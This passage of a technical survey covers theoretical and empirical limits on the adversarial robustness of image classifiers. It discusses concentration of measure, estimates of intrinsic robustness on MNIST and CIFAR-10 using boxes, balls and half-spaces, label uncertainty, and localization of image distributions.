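On a sphere of radius √n, the bound on the average distance is √(2·ln(1/ε)) + 1.52. The proof gives x a random length of at least √n, attacks the resulting vector, and shrinks the altered vector back to the sphere. Shrinking two vectors to a sphere never increases the distance between them if both start on or outside it. The 1.52 term accounts for leaving out the shorter vectors. For ε = 0.05 the bound is 3.97, which becomes 0.04 on the unit sphere when n = 10,000. The distance on the unit sphere is of order 1/√n, the same as in the existence bound and smaller than the 2019 attack's n^(−1/4).

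A similar reduction would turn the existence theorem of Fawzi and colleagues into an efficient attack on generated images if the attacker could compute the forward map, from an image to a Gaussian vector z that produces it. Their smooth generator g, which turns z into an image, would serve as the return map. An attacker who generates the image knows z and can use the transport directly. If at least half of all generated images have a label other than "cat", z has to move an average squared distance of at most 1.39 to lose the label "cat". An attacker who receives only the image must first find z, and the smoothness of g does not guarantee that this is possible in polynomial time.

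## 2019: estimating concentration from image data

The theorems discussed so far apply to distributions with a known mathematical form, such as fair bits, Gaussian numbers and uniform points in a cube. No one has a formula for the distribution of photographs, but large collections of photographs exist. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used such collections to estimate how concentrated image data are. They found sets of images that expand far less than the theorems would require in a concentrated space.

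### The smallest possible expansion

For an initial error ε and a perturbation budget b, the quantity they wanted is

κ(ε, b) = inf { μ(S_b) : μ(S) ≥ ε }.

κ(ε, b) is the smallest probability that the b-expansion of a set can have if the set has probability at least ε. For ε = 1/2, it gives the concentration function through α(b) = 1 − κ(1/2, b).

κ determines the intrinsic robustness of a distribution, which is the highest robust accuracy that any classifier with an error of at least ε can have. If a classifier errs on the set S, an attacker with budget b can succeed from exactly the points in S_b. The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore 1 − μ(S_b), which is at most 1 − κ(ε, b). Some classifiers come arbitrarily close to this limit, because every set S is the error region of some classifier, namely one that gives the true label outside S and a wrong label inside it. The intrinsic robustness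 is therefore exactly 1 − κ(ε, b). It depends on the distribution, the distance, ε and b, but not on how anyone builds or trains the classifier.

For standard Gaussian data under Euclidean distance, the isoperimetric inequality gives κ(ε, b) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) + b). With ε = 5% and b = 1, κ is 26%, so the intrinsic robustness is 74%. For photographs, κ has to be estimated from a sample of images.

### Why the sample cannot simply replace the distribution

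An obvious way to estimate concentration is to replace each set's probability with the fraction of sample points it contains, then find the set whose expansion contains the fewest sample points. This estimate is useless if every set is allowed.

Suppose a million samples are drawn from a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions, and S consists only of 50,000 of these points, or 5% of the sample. Any two samples are more than 100 apart, so expanding S by 3.97 adds no further sample points, and the estimate of κ is 5%, while the true value is 99%. S has probability zero under the Gaussian, so it should have been excluded, but this cannot be determined from the sample alone.

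An unrestricted calculation may find little on real images. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) took 2,000 training images from each of two classes and computed the lowest error that any classifier could have on them under attack. An attacker who can move each image by a distance of up to b can turn two images within 2b of each other into the same image. If the two come from different classes, every classifier must fail on one of them. Under the ℓ∞ distance, almost no such pairs existed in the three datasets they used, so the bound was almost always zero. It became informative only at b = 0.5, where an attacker can turn any two images into the same uniform grey or something close to it. The calculation is correct for those 4,000 images, but it does not show whether images outside the sample lie between them.

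### Families of sets that grow with the sample

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues restricted the search to simple sets, such as unions of T balls. A union of ten balls cannot contain 50,000 scattered points and exclude the rest, so if such a set contains 5% of a large sample, its true probability is likely to be near 5%.

Suppose the sample is large enough that, for every set in the family and for the b-expansion of every such set, the sample fraction is within γ of the true probability. Let κ_T be the smallest expansion within the family, and let κ̂_T be its estimate from the sample. Then

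κ̂_T(ε − γ, b) − γ ≤ κ_T(ε, b) ≤ κ̂_T(ε + γ, b) + γ.

The proof of the left inequality starts with the set in the family that has the smallest expansion among those of true probability at least ε. At least a fraction ε − γ of the sample lies in this set, so it is a candidate in the sample version of the problem. The fraction of the sample in its expansion exceeds the expansion's true probability by at most γ. The right inequality follows similarly from the best set for the sample.

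The argument adapts *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, in which Scott and Nowak (2006) looked for the smallest-volume set that contains a given share of the data. Volume is known in advance, so they had to estimate only each set's probability. In the concentration problem, the probabilities of both the set and its expansion are unknown, so both need to belong to simple families.

A fixed family leaves an error that more data cannot remove, because its best set may be worse than the best set overall. Allowing every set brings back the original problem. Scott and Nowak's solution was to let the family grow with the sample, and Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues did the same. Their convergence theorem lets T and the sample size m grow together under these conditions:

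1. The tolerance γ shrinks to zero, both for the sets and for their expansions.
2. The probabilities that the tolerance fails, one for each T, have a finite sum.
3. κ_T(ε, b) approaches κ(ε, b) as T grows.
4. κ does not jump at the chosen value of ε.

With probability 1, the estimate κ̂_T(ε, b) then converges to κ(ε, b). Condition 3 requires the family to approximate the expansions of sets as well as the sets themselves, because adding one isolated point to a set can greatly enlarge its expansion without changing its probability. Condition 4 is needed because the inequalities above compare κ at ε with estimates at ε − γ and ε + γ.

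The theorem says nothing about how close the estimate is for a particular sample. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, put the required sample size for T balls or boxes at the order of

n·T·log n·log T/γ².

For MNIST, n is 784. With T = 10, γ = 0.01 and a constant factor of 1, this comes to about 1.2 billion images, but MNIST has 70,000.

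### Boxes for the ℓ∞ distance

Under ℓ∞, an attacker can change every pixel value by up to b. The natural shape for this metric is a box, which sets a lowest and a highest value for each pixel. Extending each range by b at both ends gives the box's b-expansion.

The algorithm places boxes around dense clusters of images and uses what lies outside them as the error region. The team's own summary, *NeurIPS 2019 Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), outlines the steps:

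1. Estimate how crowded the surroundings of each training image are from the distance to one of its nearest neighbours, for example the 50th nearest. A short distance indicates a dense region.
2. Keep the densest fraction q of the images.
3. Divide these into T clusters with k-means, a standard method that groups each point with the nearest cluster average.
4. Enclose each cluster in a box.
5. Widen every box by b, and let S be everything outside all the widened boxes.
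6. Adjust q and T so that S contains at least the required share ε of images and as few others as possible lie within b of it.

If an image lies inside one of the original boxes, changing its pixel values by at most b leaves it inside the widened box, and therefore outside S. So every image from which an attacker can reach S lies outside all the original boxes, and the share of images outside them is an upper bound on the probability of S_b. The search succeeds if few images fall in the margins between the original boxes and the widened ones.

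For MNIST with b = 0.3 and pixel values from 0 to 1, one setting used ten boxes built from the densest 62.9% of the training images. The boxes contained far more images than that, because an image can fall inside a box without belonging to the cluster that defines it.

### Balls for the Euclidean distance

For ℓ2, the error region S is itself a union of T balls. The b-expansion of a ball is a ball with the same centre and a radius larger by b. The algorithm places the balls one at a time:

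1. For each training image u and a range of numbers k, form the ball around u that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the images not yet covered.
2. Count how many more images the ball would take in if its radius grew by b.
3. Keep the ball for which this number is smallest.
4. Repeat until T balls together contain a fraction ε of the training images.

The range of k ensures that the balls together contain the required number of images. With 50,000 training images, ε = 5% and T = 5, the balls must contain 2,500 images in total, so the first contains at least 500.

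This method is greedy, so it never changes a ball after placing it. The box algorithm is also a heuristic, and neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the best set in its family.

### Checking the set on new images

A set S chosen for its performance on the training images may do worse on others, so the team measured both S and its expansion on images not used to construct S. For one fixed set and 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured share within 1.6 percentage points of the true probability with 99% confidence, whatever the dimension. Checking a single set therefore takes far fewer images than the theorem requires for a whole family of sets at once.

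Shapes such as boxes and balls also allow an exact check of whether a test image lies within b of the region. For a ball, the check uses the image's distance from the centre. But checking a neural network's error region requires searching for a nearby error, and a failed search does not prove that none exists.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) pointed out that the experimental results do not depend on the convergence theorem. Any method of finding the set S would work, as long as its properties hold on new images. The team agreed but said the theory had helped them design the algorithms, since searching over more complicated sets would probably have produced a larger gap between training and test results.

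The check's one flaw was that the team chose the number of shapes T by comparing results on the test images, which makes the reported expansions slightly too small. The effect is probably minor, because the estimates' standard deviation across repeated runs was less than one percentage point.

### The measured expansions

The table gives the ℓ∞ results, as Prescott and colleagues reprint them. The search required S to contain at least 1% of the images for MNIST and 5% for the other datasets, roughly the error rates of the best ordinary classifiers. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The last column is 100% minus the estimated adversarial risk.

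| Dataset | Budget b | Initial error (share of test images in S) | Estimated adversarial risk (share in S_b) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.23% | 3.64% | 96.4% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 1.11% | 5.89% | 94.1% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% | 7.24% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.21% | 9.92% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% | 8.13% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 6.05% | 13.66% | 86.3% |
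| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% | 18.13% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% | 28.83% | 71.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 5.92% | 11.56% | 88.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 6.00% | 14.82% | 85.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.13% | 17.46% | 82.5% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83% | 10.17% | 89.8% |

S usually contains somewhat more of the test images than the search required, especially for SVHN. The algorithm fits the boxes to the training images, so new images fall outside them more often. The estimates are still valid because κ(ε, b) allows any set of probability at least ε.

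The expansions were even smaller under Euclidean distance. One reviewer cites a set containing 6.36% of the CIFAR-10 images, which grew to 6.56% when expanded by 0.98. If the images were uniform random points in the cube, the argument of Shafahi and colleagues would imply that any set of that size grows to at least 82% when expanded by the same distance.

### The classifiers of 2018 and 2019

Robust classifiers of the time fell well short of most of these figures. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best result the reviewers knew of was 57% accuracy under attack, from a classifier with an ordinary error rate of 13%. The found set corresponds to 81.9% accuracy under attack. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because a 13% ordinary error rate means that accuracy under attack cannot exceed 87%, but the higher error rate alone does not bring the limit close to 57%.

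Accuracy under attack can also overestimate a classifier's robustness, since a stronger attack might find more errors. Certified accuracy counts only the images for which there is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. The best certified figures the reviewers cited were about 30% for the same ℓ∞ budget and about 36% for a Euclidean budget of 0.98, where the found set corresponds to 93.4%. Later classifiers have improved on all these model results.

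MNIST was the exception. A network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 had an accuracy of 89.3% under attack at b = 0.3, only 3.5 points below the figure for the found set. A reviewer expected no meaningful limit on robustness for this dataset and distance, because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A classifier can first round every pixel to 0 or 1, and a change of 0.3 or 0.4 then usually has no effect. If the reviewer is right, the gap was small because the search missed much better sets.

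### What a found set proves

An argument from concentration requires every set of probability ε to have a large expansion, so a single set with a small expansion refutes it. The CIFAR-10 result shows that κ is at most about 18% for an initial error of about 6% and a budget of 8/255. Concentration therefore cannot force the robust accuracy of every classifier with that initial error below about 82%. If a classifier erred exactly on S, about 82% of images would have no error within the budget, so no algorithm could find one, however much computing power it used.

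For a classifier with a 6% error rate on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 16/255, the experiments give 71% as a lower bound on intrinsic robustness, apart from sampling error. One reviewer read this as an upper bound, taking it as proof that such a classifier could not have a robust accuracy above 71%, and suggested that research might be approaching a fundamental limit. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the bound. Its text correctly treats the measured value as an upper bound on concentration, but a table caption describes it as an estimated lower bound on the adversarial risk of existing classifiers. That description would be justified only if the search had found nearly the best possible set.

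Prescott and colleagues divide the error in an estimate of κ into three parts: the family of sets searched may not contain the best set, the sample may misrepresent the sets in the family, and the search may miss the best of them. Held-out images largely deal with the sampling error. The other two errors can only make the estimate too high, so a better search could show that concentration allows even more robustness.

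Prescott and colleagues tested the box algorithm on standard Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, where they could calculate the answer. For ε = 5% and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the true value of κ is 26%, but the algorithm estimated 89.75%. A rough calculation explains the difference. A cube that excludes 5% of the data must extend about 4 standard deviations from the centre in every direction. Shrinking it by 1 on every side leaves a cube that extends about 3 and excludes 89% of the data, because at least one of the 784 coordinates is likely to exceed 3 in absolute value.

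The best error region contains all points where a single coordinate exceeds 1.645. Its expansion contains the points where that coordinate exceeds 0.645, which is 26% of all points. The region is also the outside of a box with no limit in any other direction, and very large boxes approximate it closely. The family therefore contained nearly optimal sets, but drawing boxes around clusters did not produce them. Prescott and colleagues used half-spaces instead and got much lower estimates for images as well.

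Finding a set S does not give a way to train a robust classifier. The classifier in the definition of intrinsic robustness gives the true label everywhere outside S, so building it requires knowing the true labelling c for almost every possible image. Someone who knew c could label the images in S correctly too. Prescott and colleagues note that such a classifier may or may not be learnable from examples.

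The gap between the found sets and the classifiers of 2019 might therefore close with better training, or it might persist because robust classification is infeasible for reasons unrelated to concentration, as one reviewer observed. The team's summary leaves both possibilities open.

The search also does not use the images' labels. It can select any set as the error region, even one where no trained classifier would concentrate its errors, so a limit that accounted for labels could be stricter. In *From Characterizing Intrinsic Robustness to Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, Zhang later argued that inputs with uncertain labels may explain classifiers' vulnerability better than concentration does.

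## 2020 to 2022: sharper estimates and the role of labels

The sets found in 2019 gave a lower bound on intrinsic robustness but did not show how much higher it might be. Xiao Zhang and David Evans, who had both worked on those estimates, continued the work with several co-authors. They derived an upper bound from image generators, searched over half-spaces instead of boxes, and then restricted the search to sets that resemble classifiers' actual errors.

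### A limit from image generators

In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) assumed that each class of images has its own generator, which turns a vector z of independent standard Gaussian numbers into an image of that class. Fawzi and colleagues (2018) had used a single smooth generator for all classes, which must either produce images between the two classes or change very quickly as z moves from one class to another.

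The smoothness condition is local. For all but a fraction ρ of the vectors z, moving z by any distance t up to some radius r changes the image by at most L·t. Suppose a classifier errs on a fraction ε of every class. By the same isoperimetric argument that Fawzi and colleagues used, if b/L is at most r, the classifier's robust accuracy is at most

1 + ρ − Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) + b/L),

where L is the largest constant for any class. For ε = 5% and b = L, this limit is about 74%.

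The limit is higher if the errors can be spread unevenly across classes. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the classifier's only errors are on half of the images in one class. With b = L, the expansion covers 84% of that class but only 8.4% of all images, so the limit rises to 91.6%. Zhang and colleagues prove that putting all the errors in one class gives the weakest bound whenever one class is large enough to contain them all.

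Their experiments used one network that generates handwritten digits like those in MNIST and another that generates photographs from ten ImageNet classes, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. L is hard to compute for a neural network, so they estimated it by sampling. They drew 1,000 vectors z per class and compared each with 2,000 random neighbours within a distance of 0.5. For each vector, they recorded the largest ratio of the change in the image to the change in z, and they took the 99.9th percentile of these ratios as L. L was between 7.8 and 10.3 for the digits 0 to 4, and 27 for a single generator of all ten digits.

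With L = 27, the simplified bound of Fawzi and colleagues gives no information at the budgets in these experiments, which went up to 3. Their full theorem implies that, for ten equally common predicted labels, at least 18% of generated images have a perturbation of size 3 that changes the prediction. But a generator that connects all ten digits also produces shapes between them, so some of the changed predictions may be correct.

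The table compares the limits from separate generators with the best classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained. The limits assume error rates of 1.5% in every class of digits and 15% in every class of photographs, which are close to those of the most accurate of these classifiers.

| Generated data | Budget b (ℓ2) | Limit on robust accuracy | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
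| Digits | 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| Digits | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| Photographs | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| Photographs | 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| Photographs | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

The limits barely fall as b grows because b is small compared with L. For digits, a budget of 3 corresponds to moving z by only about 0.3. The sampling method underestimates L, since a random neighbour of z rarely lies in the direction where the image changes fastest. Using the true L would raise the limits.

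Zhang and colleagues also looked for a lower limit on intrinsic robustness, because a high upper limit does not prove that a robust classifier exists. They considered restricted attacks, in which the altered image must be an output of the generator. For any classifier, there is a second one that makes the same errors on generated images and no errors anywhere else. An unrestricted attacker can do no better against this second classifier than a restricted attacker does against the original. Robust accuracy under restricted attacks is therefore a lower bound on intrinsic robustness. For the trained networks, it was much higher than ordinary robust accuracy and, for the photographs, close to the upper limit. However, the search for restricted attacks can miss some, which would make the estimated lower bound too high.

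Fawzi and colleagues had given a more constructive version of this idea. Their modified classifier replaces each input with the generator's nearest output and then classifies that output. By the triangle inequality, the distance needed to change its prediction is at least half the distance needed for the original classifier under restricted attacks. Finding the nearest output is the difficult part.

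### If the generator is imperfect

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on generated images, so their comparison is fair but limited to such images. Their conclusion that adversarial examples are not inevitable for real images depends on how closely the generated images match real ones.

The 1-Wasserstein distance W between generated and real images is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the generated images to give them the distribution of the real ones. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a mismatch between the two distributions raises their upper bound on the average distance from an image to a change of prediction by at most W. This is because each real image can be paired with a generated one, at an average distance of W. If the classifier labels the two differently, the generated image is already an adversarial example. If it labels them alike,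 the attacker can move to the generated image and then to the nearest input with another label.

The same mismatch can matter much more for errors. An error region with 5% of the real images may contain no generated images at all. If the whole mismatch falls on that 5%, its images are on average 20·W from their generated partners. The region may then have to expand by about that distance before the generator's smoothness gives any information about it. A useful limit for real images therefore requires W to be far smaller than the budget b, but the experiments did not measure W.

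### Which sets expand least

Prescott and colleagues went back to searching for sets in real images, but they first worked out which sets expand least when the data are Gaussian. Their theorem covers a Gaussian with any covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. It also covers a family of distances, written ℓp with p ≥ 2, that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞. If S has probability ε, its b-expansion has probability at least

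Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) + b/‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ),

where ‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ is the largest factor by which the matrix Σ^(1/2) can increase the ℓp length of a vector.

The proof for standard Gaussian data applies the usual isoperimetric inequality to the ℓ2 expansion of S. The ℓp expansion contains this set when p ≥ 2, because the ℓp distance between two points is never larger than their ℓ2 distance. A linear map turns any other Gaussian into a standard one, and reversing the map increases distances by at most the factor in the formula.

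Prescott and colleagues identified two cases in which a half-space meets the bound exactly. Under ℓ2, the best half-space has its boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the data vary most. For example, suppose the standard deviation is 5 in one direction and 1 in all others. With b = 1, a half-space of probability 5% grows to 7.4% if its boundary is perpendicular to the first direction, and to 26% if it is perpendicular to one of the others. For standard Gaussian data under ℓ∞, the best half-space depends on a single coordinate.

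### Searching over half-spaces

These results suggested using half-spaces for images too. A half-space contains every x with w·x ≤ t, where w is a list of pixel weights whose squares sum to 1. Under ℓ∞, an attacker who changes every pixel by up to b can change w·x by up to b·‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The expansion is therefore another half-space, and the search becomes the following problem:

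minimize the share of images with w·x ≤ t + b·‖w‖₁,

subject to at least a share ε of the images having w·x ≤ t.

For a general ℓp distance, ‖w‖_q replaces ‖w‖₁, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For a fixed w, the best t is the value that just includes a fraction ε of the images, so only w requires a search.

A good w should make w·x vary widely between images while keeping ‖w‖₁ small. For a colour image with 3,072 pixel values, ‖w‖₁ ranges from 1, when all the weight is on one value, to about 55, when the weights are equal in size. The algorithm starts with the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. It raises the entries of each component to higher and higher powers, keeping their signs, and rescales the result. This gradually shifts the weight towards the largest entries. The algorithm keeps the w that gives the smallest expansion, though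 a better one may exist.

Using half-spaces takes fewer images than using unions of boxes or balls. The theoretical requirement for estimating probabilities within γ is on the order of n·log n/γ² images, which is lower than for T boxes by a factor of T·log T, or about 23 when T = 10. With a constant factor of 1, MNIST would need about 52 million images for γ = 0.01. The method needed far fewer in practice, coming within one percentage point of the true expansion after about 1,000 samples of standard Gaussian data with 784 coordinates.

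With 30,000 Gaussian samples, ε = 5% and b = 1, the estimate was 26.4%. The true value was 26%, and the earlier method's estimate was 89.75%. For ε = 50%, the estimate was 84.18% and the true value was 84.13%, while the boxes gave no useful estimate. The table shows the change for images under ℓ∞.

| Dataset | Budget b | Expansion, boxes (2019) | Expansion, half-spaces | Share in the half-space itself |
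|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.64% | 1.35% | 1.22% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 7.24% | 1.75% | 1.25% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 9.92% | 1.98% | 1.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8.13% | 5.28% | 5.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% | 5.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 28.83% | 7.34% | 5.19% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 17.46% | 8.01% | 5.24% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 10.17% | 5.56% | 5.23% |

For CIFAR-10 with b = 8/255, the half-space raises the lower bound on intrinsic robustness from about 82% to 93.7%. A classifier with 5% error is correct on only 95% of inputs even without an attack, so the true value lies between 93.7% and 95%, apart from sampling error. Concentration can therefore force such a classifier to lose at most about 1.3 percentage points of accuracy to attacks.

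Such a set can be simple. As a rough calculation, suppose one pixel's value is approximately Gaussian across images, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The 5% of images in which this value is highest form a half-space. A budget of 8/255 is about an eighth of a standard deviation, so the half-space's expansion contains 6.4% of the images, almost the same as for the best set found. But a trained classifier is unlikely to fail on exactly the images in which this pixel is brightest.

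### Sets that ignore labels

Zhang and Evans (2021) made this objection precise in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*. The concentration of a dataset does not depend on its labels, even though labels determine which images are hard to classify.

They illustrate the problem with two Gaussian classes of equal size, where a boundary midway between the centres separates the true labels. They prove that the set that expands least under ℓ2 is a half-space at the far end of one class. Suppose each centre is 3 standard deviations from the boundary and ε is 1%. The error region that expands least then begins 5 standard deviations from the boundary. All points in and near it have the same label, so even a simple classifier would get them right. A realistic classifier would make its mistakes near the boundary. With a perturbation budget of 2 standard deviations, the far region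 expands to 24% of the data, while a band of the same initial probability around the boundary expands to 37%.

Zhang and Evans therefore wanted error regions with ambiguous images. For an image with assigned label y, they define label uncertainty as

1 − (share of people who choose y) + (share who choose the most popular other label).

If an image is labeled "cat" and 70% of people choose "cat", 20% "dog" and 10% "frog", its label uncertainty is 0.5. The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the assigned label, 1 if another label is as popular as the assigned one, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. The label uncertainty of a set is the average over its images.

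The new problem is to minimize the probability of S_b over sets S with probability at least ε and label uncertainty at least some threshold. Its solution gives the highest robust accuracy of any classifier whose error region meets both conditions. The label condition only removes candidate sets, so this limit on robust accuracy is never higher than the one without labels.

### Human labels for CIFAR-10

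The human judgements came from CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of the images have a label uncertainty below 0.1, and about 2% have one above 0.7.

Classifiers tend to fail on ambiguous images. Zhang and Evans examined leading classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, and found that each classifier's errors had an average label uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 over all test images. As a network became more accurate during training, the label uncertainty of its remaining errors rose.

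They set the threshold at 0.17 and used half the test images to search for S and the other half to measure it. The search places cubes for ℓ∞ or balls for ℓ2 one at a time, much as in 2019, but keeps one only if the images in it average at least 0.17. The table gives the resulting limits on robust accuracy for ε = 5%.

| Distance | Budget b | Without labels | With label uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
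| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| ℓ2 | 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| ℓ2 | 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

For b = 8/255, the difference of 1.4 points is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was about 1 point. Zhang and Evans emphasize a different setting, an error rate of about 8%, where the limit falls from about 90% to 82%. The best classifier of the time had that error rate and a robust accuracy of 66%.

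The search does not establish that 82% is the most one can hope for, although Zhang and Evans describe it that way. As in 2019, the search found one set with a small expansion, and a better set may exist. The choice of shapes has also affected the estimates more than the labels have. For b = 8/255 and error rates of about 5% or 6%, the estimate without labels was 82% with the boxes of 2019, 92.4% with the new cubes and 93.7% with half-spaces. Zhang and Evans did not report a search over half-spaces with the label condition.

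The condition is also fairly weak because it applies to an average. If 90% of a region's images score 0.05 and the rest score 1.3, the average is 0.175. A region of mostly unambiguous images can therefore qualify, although trained classifiers might never fail on most of them.

Zhang and Evans also tested letting a classifier decline to answer. When they excluded the 2% of images with a label uncertainty above 0.7, one network's accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and its robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. If the network had failed under attack on every excluded image, its robust accuracy would have been 60.7%, so it must have failed on most of them. But the gain was less than one point because very few images are this ambiguous. Such images are also hard to identify without human labels, since an automatic method for detecting labelling errors agreed only weakly with the human judgements.

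### The gap in 2026

RobustBench lists a network from *MeanSparse* (2024) with a robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at b = 8/255 and an accuracy of 93.6% on unaltered images. The network uses a technique that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. The robust classifiers that *VanillaBench* (2026) charts for the same dataset and budget reach between 27% and 64%. The 75.28% figure comes from AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Under a single attack with 50 gradient steps, the *MeanSparse* network's accuracy was 78.2%, so its apparent robustness depends partly on the attack used.

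The table puts this result beside the estimates for the same dataset and budget.

| Classifier or error region | Error before attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier in 2021 | about 8% | 66% |
| *MeanSparse* network | 6.4% | 75.3% |
| Half-space | 5.2% | 93.7% |
| Cubes with label uncertainty | 4.9% | 91.0% |
| Cubes with label uncertainty | about 8% | about 82% |

The *MeanSparse* network loses about 18 points of accuracy to the attack, while the half-space loses only about 1 point. Although the error rates in the table differ slightly, concentration can explain very little of the network's loss. The label-uncertainty estimates leave a smaller gap, but they are not proven limits.

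Some of the loss may come from the way benchmarks count errors. They compare the prediction with the original image's label, whereas intrinsic robustness uses the altered image's true label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. They estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original labels, so people would also score only about 90% against those labels.

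Up to 10 of the points a network loses might therefore not be errors under the definition used in the theorems. The true figure could be smaller, because the human study was small and an image may have other perturbations within the budget that cause a genuine error. The images behind this figure also differ from the CIFAR-10H images with high label uncertainty, which people found ambiguous before any attack.

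Better training has already closed part of the gap. At this budget, one network from 2019 had a robust accuracy of 59.5%. The best figure was 66% in 2021 and had risen to about 71% before Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74%. Feature suppression then raised it to 75.3%. The images and the budget stayed the same, so no property of the data can explain the gain of about 16 points since 2019.

More computing power alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters and fitted curves that predict robustness from network size and the amount and quality of synthetic training data. Predicted robustness levels off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as their best network needed. This forecast applies to their training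 method, and a more efficient method could follow a different curve.

The estimates of intrinsic robustness cannot show whether such a method exists, so the remaining gap could be due to inefficient training or to a real obstacle to learning.

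## 2023 to 2026: whether image classes are concentrated or localized

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 estimates cover images with at most 3,072 pixel values, while a 400 by 400 colour photograph has 480,000. In a concentrated space, adversarial examples get relatively closer to the original inputs as the dimension grows. Whether this holds for photographs depends on how much of the space an image class fills at higher resolutions.

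### Localized distributions

A distribution is localized if nearly all of its probability lies in a region of exponentially small volume. More exactly, there must be a region Q with probability at least 1 − θ and volume at most

C · exp(−a·n),

where θ is small, C is a constant and a is a positive number that we can call the localization rate. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, introduced this property under the name "concentration". Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, renamed it to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

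For example, suppose the pixel values of a "dark" image are independent and uniform between 0 and 0.4, and those of a "bright" image are independent and uniform between 0.6 and 1. With n = 3,072, each class fills less than 10⁻¹²²² of the unit cube, and its localization rate is ln 2.5, or 0.92. The closest dark and bright images are 0.2·√n, or about 11, apart in Euclidean distance. A classifier that averages the pixel values and outputs "bright" when the average exceeds 0.5 makes no errors, and no perturbation shorter than 5.5 can change its output.

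A distribution can be both localized and concentrated, as the 2024 paper points out using uniform distributions like the dark class. Localization compares a class's probability with its volume, whereas concentration describes how sets expand under the distribution itself. The dark class is a product distribution, so MUCIO can move 99% of dark images into any set that contains 10% of them by changing at most 291 of the 3,072 values. But turning a dark image into a bright one requires changing every value, so the two classes taken together are not concentrated.

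### Why a robust classifier requires localization

Pal, Sulam and Vidal assume that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and that an attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to b. If a classifier's error under attack is at most θ, then for at least one class the attacker succeeds on at most a fraction θ of the inputs. Let A be the region the classifier assigns to this class, and let A⁻ be the part of A that is more than b from every point outside A. The class's inputs that withstand the attack all lie in A⁻, so A⁻ contains at least 1 − θ of the class's probability.

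Expanding A⁻ by b gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which gives a lower bound on the volume of an expanded set, then implies

vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ vol(A⁻)^(1/n) + b · vol(unit ball)^(1/n).

Since A lies inside the unit ball, the last term is at least b · vol(A)^(1/n). Rearranging gives

vol(A⁻) ≤ (1 − b)ⁿ · vol(A) ≤ exp(−b·n) · vol(A),

so the class is localized at rate b. With n = 3,072 and b = 0.01, A⁻ has at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume of A.

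The theorem is weaker than it looks, because it also assumes that no perturbation of size b can take an input outside the unit ball. All the data therefore lie in a ball of radius 1 − b, which has (1 − b)ⁿ of the unit ball's volume. This assumption alone makes every class localized at rate b. Assuming that a robust classifier exists improves only the constant C, from the volume of the whole ball to the volume of A.

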